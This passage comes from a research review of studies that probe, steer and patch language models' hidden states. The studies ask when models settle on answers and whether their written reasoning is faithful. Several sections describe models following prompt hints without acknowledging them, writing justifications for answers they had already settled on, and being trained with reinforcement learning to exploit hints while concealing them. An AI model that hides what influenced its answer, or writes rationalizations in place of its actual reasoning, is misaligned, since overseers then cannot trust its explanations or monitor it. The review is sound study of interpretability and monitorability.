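The probe tests whether the answer can be read from the model's internal state, the forced answer tests whether the model already leans toward it, and the monitor tests whether the text has revealed it. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were accurate almost from the start, while the monitor took much longer to become accurate. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps deliberating in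 text after it is already confident of its answer.

They measured this with the difference between the slopes of two accuracy curves, averaged over the length of the reasoning:

rate = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
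| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is strong for DeepSeek-R1 but much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose rate on the hard questions is still about half its rate on the easy ones. The rate would be zero even if the text hid the model's answer by the same margin throughout, because the two curves would be parallel. A low rate is therefore informative only if the curves also start close together, as they did on GPQA-Diamond.

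Even on easy questions, the answer the probe predicted sometimes changed as the model reasoned. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU-Redux responses, though, the probe's confidence started at 90 percent or more and never fell below that. One of these questions asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, while the probe's confidence barely moved. On a question about the output of a line of Python, the probe predicted the answer for Python 2 until the model wrote that the question concerned Python 3, and then the prediction changed along with the text.

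Changes of mind in the text were also less common when the probe was confident. In the 215 confident responses, the monitor found 0.020 reconsiderations, sudden realizations or reversals per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. But Boppana and colleagues found that these moments did not consistently come before or after shifts in the probe's prediction. The order varied with the model, the dataset and the analysis settings.

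The timing also depended on model size. In smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the final answer to an MMLU-Redux question was harder to read from the internal state at the start of the reasoning. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the accuracy of these readings started near chance and improved mostly in the second half of the reasoning. A small model may have to work out an answer that a large model recalls immediately.

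Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, look for the step at which a model reaches its final guess. They cut the reasoning at each step and sample answers from there, which takes up to one extra pass per step. They then train a probe to find the same point in a single pass, and it did so in several model families. After this point the model no longer changes its answer on its own, but Cox and colleagues' results on anachronisms show that even a stable answer may change in response to opposite reasoning.

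Boppana and colleagues also stopped the reasoning once their probe's confidence reached a set threshold. With a 95 percent threshold on MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 kept 97 percent of its original accuracy and used 68 percent fewer tokens. Most of the text was unnecessary for getting these answers right, though the model may still have benefited from the part it wrote before the cut.

### Multi-step arithmetic

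Arithmetic gives the clearest evidence that the answer isn't settled before the reasoning is written. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, made problems out of short equations with single-digit values, such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?. Each prompt included three worked examples, so the models wrote out their work step by step and solved nearly all the problems.

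Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each token position and layer on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000. The test problems contained no sums that appeared in training. The table gives the highest accuracy any probe reached in predicting Qwen2.5-7B's final answer, first among positions before the reasoning and then among positions from the start of the reasoning onward.

| Steps needed to reach the answer | Before the reasoning (%) | During the reasoning (%) |
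|---|---|---|
| One | 35.8 | 100 |
| Two, in the order given | 21.6 | 94.7 |
| Two, in reverse order | 17.9 | 97.4 |
| Two, with an irrelevant equation | 17.2 | 100 |
| Three | 18.1 | 100 |

Even the low figures before the reasoning probably overstate what the probes could read. On two-step problems in reverse order, five of the nine models have exactly the same figure, 17.8 percent, most likely because their probes learned to output the most common digit. The results of intermediate steps, such as the value of B, were easier to read early, at 29 to 67 percent across the nine models.

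The models' accuracy without reasoning supports the same conclusion. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B with and without written reasoning. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 20 to 90 percent on GSM8K's math word problems and from 2 to 89 percent on a set of long arithmetic expressions. On judgments of cause and effect, it scored 56 percent without reasoning and 55 percent with it. In arithmetic, then, the model usually doesn't have the correct answer before it writes out its reasoning.

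A model could still settle on a method before working out the result. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, tested this in Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. They paired problems that had the same numbers and story but differed by one operation, then copied the internal states at one problem's tokens into the model's run on the other. This patching had its full effect on the final answer up to layer 22, but only 21 percent of that effect by layer 36. In pairs that differed only in their numbers, the effect dropped later, from 62 percent at layer 39 to 26 percent at layer 40.

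Qu and Gomes conclude that the model selects its operations in earlier layers and fills in the numbers in later ones. The model can attend to the problem again at every token of its reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that a complete plan exists before the model writes the first word.

### What a failed probe leaves open

Kudo and colleagues treat a failed probe as evidence that the model has not yet computed a value. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) shows that this inference can be unreliable, using a digit that the model only has to copy. Shalev Merin wrote ten versions of each question that differed in one digit, subtracted the average of the ten states from each state, and trained a probe on the differences. At the last prompt token, this probe identified the digit with an average accuracy of 79 to 88 percent in three models and 92 to 97 percent in a fourth.

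An ordinary probe, which is given one prompt at a time, identified the same digit only 12 to 27 percent of the time. With 45,000 training questions, it reached at most 52 percent. The digit was present in the state, but its effect was small compared with that of everything else that varied between questions.

Successful probes can also mislead. Probes could read the number in an irrelevant sentence and the name of a color equally well from the state at the last prompt token. If a state contains both 2 and 3, a probe might compute the sum, 5, even if the model never did.

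Shalev Merin then tested Kudo and colleagues' conclusion without relying on probes. The model answered with no written steps, and an ordinary probe could read the intermediate result at the last prompt token with up to 58 percent accuracy. To test whether the model used this result, Shalev Merin paired similar problems and patched states from one into the other. If the model had computed the intermediate value and carried it forward, the patched value should have changed the final answer by a predictable amount.

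That happened in only 0.2 to 0.3 percent of pairs, even when the patch replaced the whole state at every layer and at all five positions between the relevant equation and the token before the answer. Patching the original number in the equation produced the predicted change in 88 to 90 percent of pairs. These results support Kudo and colleagues' conclusion but don't rule out a weak early answer, since the patch produced the other problem's answer in 8 percent of pairs with different answers. The method was inconclusive when the model did write out its steps.

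A probe can also read a value from a state that the model doesn't use. Shalev Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country that contains a given city, so the model had to identify the country without writing it. Patching the state at one position changed the answer in 85 percent of pairs. At a later token, a probe could still read the country with 92 to 100 percent accuracy, but replacing the whole state there had no effect.

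### The next word or the final answer

Another problem with probing during the reasoning is that, just before the model writes a name, its state has to contain whatever is needed to produce that name. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) studied this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using puzzles whose prompts list several candidates, only one of which is correct. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7 percent of the puzzles when it wrote out its reasoning.

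At the end of the prompt, the researchers' probe identified the final answer 17.8 percent of the time, compared with 18.0 percent for random guessing. They then measured how its accuracy changed around the first mention of the answer in the model's conclusion.

| Position | Accuracy for the final answer (%) |
|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 17.8 |
| 16 tokens before the model writes the answer | 18.2 |
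| 4 tokens before | 39.3 |
| 1 token before | 85.7 |
| 2 tokens after | 38.9 |

A commitment should remain readable after the model has stated it, but here the signal fades within two tokens. The probe appears to have detected the coming word. To test this directly, Han and colleagues looked at places where the model was about to name a wrong candidate and had not yet mentioned the right one. They trained one probe to predict the next candidate and another to predict the final answer, and compared how far each beat guessing:

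gap = (accuracy for the next name − chance) − (accuracy for the final answer − chance)

For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6 percent of the time, against a chance rate of 23.4 percent. The second was right 22.1 percent of the time, against 18.6 percent. The first probe's margin over chance was therefore about 70 percentage points larger than the second's. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was 57.5 points. The Qwen result also held at three of the four earlier layers tested. At the earliest of the four, neither the next candidate nor the final answer was readable.

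Han and colleagues tested whether the probe failed to find the final answer because it was too weak. They added an artificial signal for the correct candidate to the states. At a tenth of its full strength, the signal raised the probe's accuracy from 22.1 to 31.7 percent. The probe would therefore have detected a modest signal of that kind, but the model might represent its answer in some other way.

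The same researchers found the opposite pattern on MMLU. They applied an attention probe like Boppana and colleagues' to Qwen3-8B with long reasoning, at positions where the next option letter in the text was not the final answer. Compared with a baseline that always predicted the most common letter, probing scored 0.628 higher for the final answer but only 0.230 higher for the next letter. Probing could also predict the final answer before the model had mentioned any option, with a margin of 0.402.

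On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own wrong answer 79.8 percent of the time and the correct answer 11.5 percent, so it was tracking what the model would answer. A probe for the final answer therefore doesn't always detect the next word. The two experiments used different tasks, probes and positions. Han and colleagues tried to vary these one at a time, but some of the probes did not train properly, so it remains unclear which difference reversed the result.

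These findings don't contradict *Reasoning Theater*, since the model may recall an MMLU answer but has to work out the puzzles. They mean that anyone who claims to have found an early commitment inside the reasoning should also test how well the same states predict the next candidate in the text.

### What steering shows

To test whether their probe's direction w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the state at one layer, with a strength α:

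h′ = h + αw

They applied this at every token after the prompt and measured how often a correct "yes" became "no" or the reverse. For comparison, they added random directions of the same length at right angles to w. The probe's direction changed more answers than the random directions did, for all five models on every task. The effect of random directions tended to level off at around half the answers, which the researchers would expect if strong steering simply reduced the model to guessing. Random directions affected the larger models less, so the contrast was clearest for those models.

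Esakkiraja and colleagues took the difference between the model's average internal states before reasoning in runs with and without a tool call. They added this difference while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote. For two sets of requests, When2Call and BFCL, the table gives the percentage of 100 decisions that changed at the strongest setting. The percentage was highest for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL.

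| Model | When2Call, call prevented | When2Call, call induced | BFCL, call prevented | BFCL, call induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 49 | 62 | 26 | 53 |
| Qwen3-4B without reasoning | 18 | 29 | 20 | 27 |
| GLM-Z1-9B with reasoning | 11 | 21 | 58 | 79 |

Their abstract gives the range as 7 to 79 percent. As a control, they used a direction of similar strength for an unrelated true-or-false task, and it changed no decisions. The effect therefore depends on this particular direction, not just on disturbing the model.

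Neither experiment shows that the pre-reasoning state settled the answer. In both, the researchers kept adding the direction while the model wrote its reasoning and its final decision. A direction that means "yes" could change the answer by pushing the model toward "yes" as it writes that decision. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the intervention before the model states its answer.

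Steering changed more of Qwen3-4B's decisions with reasoning than without it in every comparison, and more than twice as many on When2Call. This suggests that some of the effect works through the reasoning, though a longer response also gives steering more tokens to act on, which could account for part of the difference.

A stricter experiment would change only the pre-reasoning state and then feed the model its original reasoning by teacher forcing. If the answer still changed, the pre-reasoning state must have affected it other than through the wording of the reasoning. If the answer changed only when the model could write new reasoning, the pre-reasoning state would still affect the answer, but through the text.

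When Cox and colleagues steered GPT-OSS-20B, the effect was almost no larger than that of steering in random directions, even on anachronisms, where the early answer was readable. Han and colleagues also tried steering, but it changed none of 400 answers at the position where it should have worked best, so they draw no conclusion from it.

### The reasoning that follows a steered answer

Steered models often wrote reasons for the answer the researchers had imposed. In one of Cox and colleagues' examples, a model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that a sentence about Messi shooting a free throw was plausible. In another, a model correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand but then rejected the statement that they were the cheapest.

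Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini sort such responses into three main kinds: confabulation, where false premises support the conclusion; non-entailment, where the premises are true but the conclusion does not follow; and hallucination, where the premises are false and the conclusion does not follow. In a random sample of 200, it labeled 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment and 108 as hallucination, and wrongly labeled the other 5 as sound. When it classified the same responses again, it gave the same label 81.5 percent of the time.

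More than half of the sample was therefore incoherent, and less than a quarter was coherent invention. The researchers argue that non-entailment shows the answer bypassing the reasoning, since the steps stayed correct while the conclusion changed. That is true of the steered runs, but steering the answer tokens directly would produce the same pattern.

Esakkiraja and colleagues used two language models as judges to compare each steered response with the original. When steering induced a tool call, the judges agreed on a category in 161 cases. In 108 of these, the steered model invented facts, parameter values or user wishes, and in 48 it noted an obstacle and dismissed it. For instance, when the steered model was asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, it set the volume to 100.

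When steering prevented a tool call, the models made something up in only 4 of 88 cases. They mostly hedged, wavered or argued smoothly for the new decision. The difference from cases where steering caused a call suggests that how often models make things up depends heavily on the task. A model that calls an unsuitable tool has to supply parameters that the user never gave, which the judges counted as confabulation, while a model that declines to call a tool has no parameters to fill in.

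These examples show that a model can write a justification for a decision that researchers forced by editing its hidden states, but not how often a model justifies an answer it had already settled on without such intervention. Experiments that put a hint in the prompt are closer to ordinary use because the researchers don't directly edit the hidden states.

### Whether the answer passes through the reasoning

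Researchers can also disturb the reasoning and leave the early state alone. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent cut the reasoning short, and many of the model's decisions changed. Even more changed when they replaced the missing part with meaningless filler of the same length. Much of the effect therefore came from disrupting the format, which pushed the model back toward speaking almost every time.

To isolate the effect of the reasoning's content, they compared responses that kept the first half of the original reasoning with responses that had only filler. Keeping the first half moved decisions back toward those the model had made with its full reasoning, an effect they describe as modest but statistically reliable. For this task, the reasoning contributed to the decision but was not its only source.

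Kudo and colleagues changed the model's hidden states as it solved their arithmetic problems. Once the model had written its steps, changing the states at those steps, especially the last ones, could change the final answer, but changing the states at the original equations could not. The model was evidently taking its results from the text it had just written.

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, turned this kind of test into a score. They took states from a run without reasoning, patched them in at the positions of the reasoning tokens, and measured the drop R in the log-probability of a reference answer. They did the same at random positions outside the reasoning to get a control drop C. At each layer, the score is

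index = (R − C) / (R + C)

with negative values and very small effects set to zero. A drop of 0.3 for the reasoning and 0.1 for the control gives an index of 0.5. The researchers call values near zero a possible "bypass" of the reasoning.

On 20 questions that require combining everyday facts, the index averaged over all layers was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small model trained to reason, and 0.0065 for phi-4, a model almost four times its size. It was 0.0014 for Qwen3-8B and zero for Qwen3-4B. On questions about common misconceptions, nearly all values were close to zero.

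A low index can have other causes. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out that the model may move information from the reasoning tokens to other positions in early layers, after which patching the reasoning has no effect. The control positions can also include the question, so the index is zero if damaging the question hurts the answer as much as damaging the reasoning does, even though both matter. The published figures also need checking, since two models, phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, have identical entries in every column.

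Mehrafarin and Konstas moved states in the opposite direction. They patched states from a model's reasoning tokens, one at a time, into the last prompt token of a run in which the model had to answer directly. On average over 25 tasks, 17 percent of the states from LLaMA 3.1 8B and 28 percent from Qwen 2.5 7B led to the correct answer. A single state from the reasoning is therefore sometimes enough for the model to answer correctly without the reasoning text.

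They then built a direction for each question from the states that had worked and those that had failed, and turned the last prompt state to point in that direction. Accuracy with direct answers rose from 46 to 85 percent for LLaMA and from 52 to 86 percent for Qwen. Both results were higher than with full reasoning, which reached 69 and 77 percent. The direct responses averaged only 19 tokens.

This doesn't mean that the answers were settled before the models reasoned. Mehrafarin and Konstas needed the correct answer to decide which states had worked, so each direction contained information that the model did not have at the end of the prompt. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy was no better than without them. The states that worked were specific to each question, and the researchers obtained them by letting the model reason first.

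## Detecting rationalized answers before and after the reasoning

A hint in the prompt can change a model's answer, and the written reasoning often doesn't mention the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to detect such answers before and after the reasoning. They found a signal at both points, and it was stronger after the reasoning. However, the labels only record whether the hint changed the answer, so they don't show when the model settled on it.

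### One question with every possible hint

Suppose a model has to choose the capital of Connecticut from four options: Bridgeport (A), Hartford (B), New Haven (C) and Stamford (D). Without a hint, it picks Hartford. Mirtaheri and Belkin then ask the question again once for each option, with a hint that favors it. The results might look like this:

| Hinted option | Answer with the hint | Label |
|---|---|---|
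| Bridgeport | Hartford | Resistant |
| Hartford | Hartford | Aligned |
| New Haven | New Haven | Motivated |
| Stamford | Stamford | Motivated |

Occasionally a model switches to an option that is neither its original answer nor the hinted one, and these runs fit none of the three labels. A motivated answer can also be correct. For example, if the model picked New Haven without a hint and a hint then moved it to the correct answer, Hartford, that answer would count as motivated.

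The answer alone identifies a resistant run, so the harder task is to tell motivated runs from aligned ones.

### Models, questions and hints

Mirtaheri and Belkin tested Qwen3-8B (with its reasoning mode on), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. They drew questions from MMLU, the science exam ARC-Challenge, the algebra set AQuA and CommonsenseQA, and kept the training and test questions separate. All answers came from greedy decoding, so random sampling could not cause a switch. There were three types of hint:

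- **Sycophancy:** the prompt states that an expert favors the option.
- **Consistency:** the conversation already contains a reply from the model that gives the option, and the user asks it to explain its reasoning.
- **Metadata:** a tag in the prompt's markup lists the option as the correct choice.

Consistency hints produced the most motivated answers and metadata hints the fewest. Models resisted hints most often on algebra questions and followed them most often on common-sense questions.

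To study unacknowledged influence, the researchers dropped every run whose reasoning contained the word "hint", "expert" or "metadata". A check with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, suggested that this filter caught nearly all mentions of the hints. They did not apply the filter to consistency hints, where the model may refer to its earlier reply. A model that defends that reply is also doing what the user asked, so these runs are weaker evidence of concealed influence.

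### A probe based on similarity

The main probe is a recursive feature machine, which scores a new hidden state by comparing it with the training states. It measures the similarity of two states x and x′ with

k(x, x′) = exp(−√((x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′)) / L)

Here M is a matrix that determines how much each direction in the hidden state counts, and L sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The score is a weighted sum of the new state's similarities to all the training states. After fitting the weights, the method finds the directions in which a small change to the state would change the score most, gives them more influence in M, and fits the weights again. Mirtaheri and Belkin repeat this ten times.

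For example, suppose each state has two numbers and only the first matters. M will end up giving the second no weight, so (1, 0) and (1, 5) will have a similarity of 1. With L = 1, (1, 0) and (3, 0) will have a similarity of e^(−2), or about 0.14.

This nonlinear probe usually beat a linear one, especially before the reasoning, although the linear probe did better on Llama after the reasoning. The advantage may come partly from the probe's own computation, since it can test whether the hinted option matches the model's preferred one, which a linear probe generally can't.

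### Results at both ends

For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-5-nano the whole prompt, the reasoning and the answer, and told it which option the hint favored and how the prompt presented the hint. They asked it to rate from 0 to 1 how likely it was that the hint had motivated the answer.

Among runs that ended on the hinted option, the probe on the pre-reasoning state separated motivated from aligned runs about as well as GPT-5-nano did. The probe on the post-reasoning state did much better than GPT-5-nano for Qwen and Gemma, and somewhat better for Llama. On one science question, Qwen answered A without a hint and B with a metadata hint. GPT-5-nano classified the second answer as not motivated by the hint, while the post-reasoning probe gave it a score of 0.954 for being motivated.

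The early comparison includes only runs that will end on the hinted option, and nobody knows at that point which runs those are. Mirtaheri and Belkin therefore also trained early probes to distinguish motivated runs from all others, including resistant ones. The probes' AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.82 when averaged for each model by dataset or by hint type.

GPT-5-nano had no training examples, while the probes learned from many labeled runs of the same model with the same dataset and type of hint. GPT-5-nano's weaker performance after the reasoning therefore doesn't show that the text lacked the necessary information. A text classifier trained on the same labels would be a fairer comparison.

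### What the motivated label measures

The label compares the model's answers with and without the hint, not two moments in one run. A probe that separates motivated from aligned runs therefore predicts whether the model would have chosen the hinted option without the hint. The label would be the same whether the hint decided the answer immediately or gradually influenced the reasoning, and even if the model had written no reasoning.

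An aligned run can also contain post-hoc rationalization. If the model recalls Hartford immediately and the hint also favors Hartford, the reasoning may only justify an answer the model already had. Cox and colleagues found that probes can often detect a model's answer before the reasoning, even when there is no hint.

A probe could also predict the label through a shortcut, such as detecting whether the model is unsure. Suppose a model is unsure about half the questions and follows every hint on them, but never changes its answer on the other half. With four options, each unsure question gives three motivated runs and one aligned run, while each sure question gives one aligned run and three resistant ones. A probe that detected only whether the model was unsure, and not which option the hint favored, would separate motivated from aligned runs with an AUROC of 0.75, and motivated runs from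 all others with an AUROC of 0.90.

A probe could also use whether the hinted option is correct. Suppose a model answers 75 percent of four-option questions correctly without a hint, and is equally likely to follow any hint that disagrees with its answer. The hinted option would be right in 75 percent of aligned runs but only about 8 percent of motivated ones. A probe that detected only whether the hinted option was right would reach an AUROC of 0.83.

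These examples are artificial, but both shortcuts probably exist to some extent in the real data. Mirtaheri and Belkin compare their probes with GPT-5-nano and with linear probes, but not with predictions based on the question's difficulty or the hint's correctness. They note that models may process correct hints differently from misleading ones.

Mirtaheri and Belkin made their labels by deleting the hint and asking the model the question again, which anyone can do when the hint is known. A probe would make the second answer unnecessary, but it would be most useful for influences that nobody knows to remove. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only multiple-choice questions with explicit hints, and they leave open which features the probes use and whether those features cause motivated reasoning.

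### When the hint can be read

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify the hinted option, whether or not the model followed the hint. For Qwen on MMLU with sycophancy hints, the layer 20 probe's accuracy was 0.99 at the start of the reasoning, fell close to chance (0.25) in the middle, and rose to 0.95 at the end. An earlier study of Qwen2.5-7B, *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models* (2025), also found that probes could consistently identify the hinted option at the end of the reasoning.

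The high accuracy at the start is unsurprising, since the prompt names the option shortly before the model begins to write. Later tokens can still retrieve the hint from the prompt, so the fall in the middle doesn't mean that the model has lost it.

Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hinted option as it approaches its answer. But the hinted option is also readable at the end of runs in which the model rejects it, so the U-shaped curve does not distinguish motivated from resistant reasoning.

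### Hints that work through the reasoning

A hint can influence the answer by changing the reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions the hint. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this with a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. They found 40 MMLU questions on which a hint for a wrong option made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose that option. For each question, they picked one response that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first sentence of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint and had the model generate 100 continuations. They then repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

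The more of the reasoning Macar and colleagues copied, the more often the model chose the hinted option. The increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint influences many small choices, such as which facts to recall and when to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a reconsideration, appeared 30 percent less often in responses with a hint.

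The experiment shows that the text can carry the hint's influence, but it doesn't show when the original model settled on its answer. A model that had decided immediately could still write an argument that gradually persuades a reader who hasn't seen the hint. To tell whether the model decided immediately or gradually, researchers would also need to cut off the original, hinted run at each sentence and make the model answer.

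Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, also argue that leaving a hint out of the reasoning doesn't prove that the model rationalized its answer. They studied three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, in cases where a hint changed the answer but the reasoning didn't mention it. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed the answer in more than 20 percent of these cases in many settings, and in up to 60 percent for one model. The written reasoning affected the answer in those cases, but in most of the others the model didn't need it.

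They suggest that models often leave out the hint because an explanation can't include everything. As evidence, they sampled many responses and found that Gemma-3-4B had about a 0.9 chance of mentioning a hint attributed to a professor in at least one of 16 responses. This measure is generous, because if every response had the same chance of mentioning the hint, a chance of only 13 percent would produce this result. For the other two models, the chance of at least one mention stayed below 0.5, and extra samples made little difference when the hints were in metadata or visual markers.

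### What the late probe may take from the text

A model's internal state after reasoning can reflect everything it has written, including weak arguments and a failure to reconsider. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) measured how much of the success of a probe applied after the reasoning could be explained by such clues in the text. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B math problems without a hint and kept correct solutions as examples of genuine reasoning. When a model was wrong, they asked again with a hint for the right answer, and kept the response if the model switched without mentioning the hint.

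They then removed the hint, ran each model over the question and its response by teacher forcing, and trained a probe on the state at the final token. The table compares the probe's AUROC with three baselines.

| Predictor | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Simple features of the text | 0.626 | 0.703 |
| Classifier trained on the text | 0.611 | 0.751 |
| Probe given only the question | 0.646 | 0.664 |
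| Probe on the final state | 0.752 | 0.835 |

The late probe beat the best baseline by 0.11 for Llama and 0.08 for Qwen, so much of its success above chance could come from the text or the question. The question alone is informative because the genuine solutions come from problems the model solved on its first attempt, and the hinted ones come from problems it failed. With the hint removed, the final state depends only on the question and the response, so the extra signal in it must come from how the model processes them, and a stronger text classifier might also find that signal.

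The labels are also uncertain, because Angdembay and colleagues sampled the answers. Llama solved 59 percent of the hinted problems when it tried them again without a hint. Llama failed two more attempts on only 25 percent of its problems, and Qwen did so on 29 percent. Many answers that appeared to depend on the hint could therefore have occurred without it. The probes did better on the problems that the models failed both times, which suggests that noisy labels had lowered the probes' performance. Mirtaheri and Belkin avoided this randomness with greedy decoding, although a small change in wording could still switch a model's answer between two options with nearly equal probability.

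### Steering toward disclosure

*Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* (2026) reports that faithful reasoning corresponds partly to linear directions in the middle and later layers. Steering along them restored what the study calls monitorability in up to 46 percent of cases, with side effects below 5 percent.

However, steering may change only whether a model mentions the hint. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) found that steering reliably increased acknowledgment only in Gemma-3 12B, the largest of three models. The models used the hint about as often as before but concealed it less. A direction that controls disclosure would be useful for oversight, but it may not be what makes a model follow the hint.

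### Early answers and steps that change nothing

Researchers can also study the timing of an answer without hints. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the reasoning of nine models on seven benchmarks into steps. At the end of each step, they converted the hidden state into next-token probabilities and recorded the probability of the correct answer. They treated a probability above 0.3 as commitment to that answer, and checked whether the answer had appeared in the text yet. The two measures agreed on 61.9 percent of steps on average.

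Li and colleagues distinguish five kinds of mismatch, two of which matter most here:

- **Premature convergence:** the model commits to the answer at least two steps before the text states it.
- **Confabulated steps:** the two measures disagree, and the probability changes by less than 0.02 from one step to the next.

A "confabulated" step, in this sense, can be true and logically valid. Confabulated steps made up 58.0 percent of detected mismatches, compared with 1.4 percent for premature convergence. An estimated 85.4 percent of these steps came from responses without premature convergence, so the two patterns are largely separate.

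Li and colleagues interpret confabulated steps as text that a model writes after settling on its answer. In 314 responses they examined more closely, the probability of the correct answer averaged 0.851 during these steps, and the committed answer never changed. When they replaced the text of steps that fit only this category, accuracy hardly changed.

Their definition also includes steps where the answer has appeared in the text but its probability is still below 0.3. By their own measure, such a step can't have been written after the model committed to the answer. The 85.4 percent figure makes this a serious concern, because several committed steps before the text states the answer would normally count as premature convergence too. In Gemma 3 27B, for example, a feature of the model compresses its output probabilities, so all 5,880 of its mismatches counted as confabulated steps and none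 of its responses showed premature convergence. Without Gemma, confabulated steps still made up 56.5 percent of mismatches, but some of them may be ambiguous in the same way.

The measure also tracks the correct answer rather than the one the model eventually gives, so it can miss commitment to a wrong answer. It uses next-token probabilities, which may be low just because the model is about to write something else. These limits matter for detecting rationalization because a model that follows a misleading hint commits to a wrong answer.

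When a model settles on its answer does not show whether a hint influenced that answer. The model can settle late in a motivated run, if the hint gradually shapes its reasoning, and immediately in an aligned run. Researchers could measure both timing and influence by tracking the chosen answer through each hinted run and comparing the result with a run without the hint.

### Models trained to rationalize

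Training a model to justify answers that it already has gives researchers examples with known labels. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned OLMo-3-7B-Think on three kinds of puzzle with the correct answer in the prompt. The model learned to write out a normal solution anyway. To detect this, they did not use a probe but compared the probability of the model's answer with and without its reasoning:

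necessity = (log p_with − log p_without) / −(log p_with + log p_without)

A necessity near 0 means that the answer is about as likely without the reasoning as with it. As training progressed, necessity fell below its starting value on all three puzzles, as the researchers expected. But the score can exaggerate the value of reasoning when both probabilities are high. If the reasoning raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.99, necessity is 0.83, almost as high as the 0.91 for a rise from 0.10 to 0.90.

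The labels are also not certain. Liu and colleagues argue that the reasoning cannot contribute to an answer that the prompt already contains, but a model could still work out the puzzle instead of copying the answer. Their test of this model removed the reasoning but left the answer in the prompt, so the low score shows that the model could copy the answer. It does not show that the model did so when it wrote a full solution.

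In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar used reinforcement learning to train a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to exploit hints without mentioning them. The trained model answered 98 percent of questions correctly with hints and 38 percent without. They looked for what had changed inside the model using transcoders, which are separate networks that approximate a model's computations. Other researchers had trained these transcoders on the original Gemma. The transcoders were least accurate on the trained model in layers 20 to 23, which suggests that training had added new computation there. But the part of the change specific to hints was only about a tenth of the total, so the method could not separate the use of hints from harmless changes in format.

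Detectors trained on such examples may not work on ordinary responses. Angdembay and colleagues told seven models to justify a given correct answer, then removed the instruction and trained probes to distinguish these responses from genuine solutions. The probes beat chance for every model. The researchers then tested the Llama and Qwen probes on responses that human annotators had labeled faithful or unfaithful, and found no reliable transfer.

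Probes trained on the hinted mathematics answers transferred slightly better. On Llama's wrong answers, they separated faithful from unfaithful reasoning with an AUROC of 0.616, averaged over all layers. A probe trained with the same labels on the questions alone reached only 0.413, so the difficulty of the questions probably doesn't explain the transfer. For Qwen, the corresponding probe was no better than chance (0.484), although one trained on hinted logic questions reached 0.553.

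## Whether models themselves check their output against an earlier intention

In the experiments so far, researchers compared a model's earlier and later states from outside. A model could also make this comparison itself, because attention gives later tokens access to the states at earlier ones. If a user asks a model whether it meant to write a certain word, the model could check that word against what it had been about to write. Some models' answers depend on their earlier states, although their explanations can still be false.

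### An unlikely word in the model's reply

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this on nine Claude models, with most of the detailed results from Claude Opus 4.1. The experiment uses a prefill, which is text that someone else writes into the model's side of the conversation. A trial has four steps:

1. The prompt gives a short sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and tells the model to say immediately which word it thinks about when it reads the line.
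2. Lindsey fills in the reply with a random word, such as "bread".
3. The next turn asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident.
4. The model replies, and Claude Sonnet 4 judges whether it claimed the word or disowned it.

The model usually calls the word an accident, which is correct. But any reader can see that "bread" doesn't fit the sentence, so the model might have reread the sentence, worked out what it would have said, and found "bread" unlikely. Or it might have consulted the prediction it formed before the word appeared.

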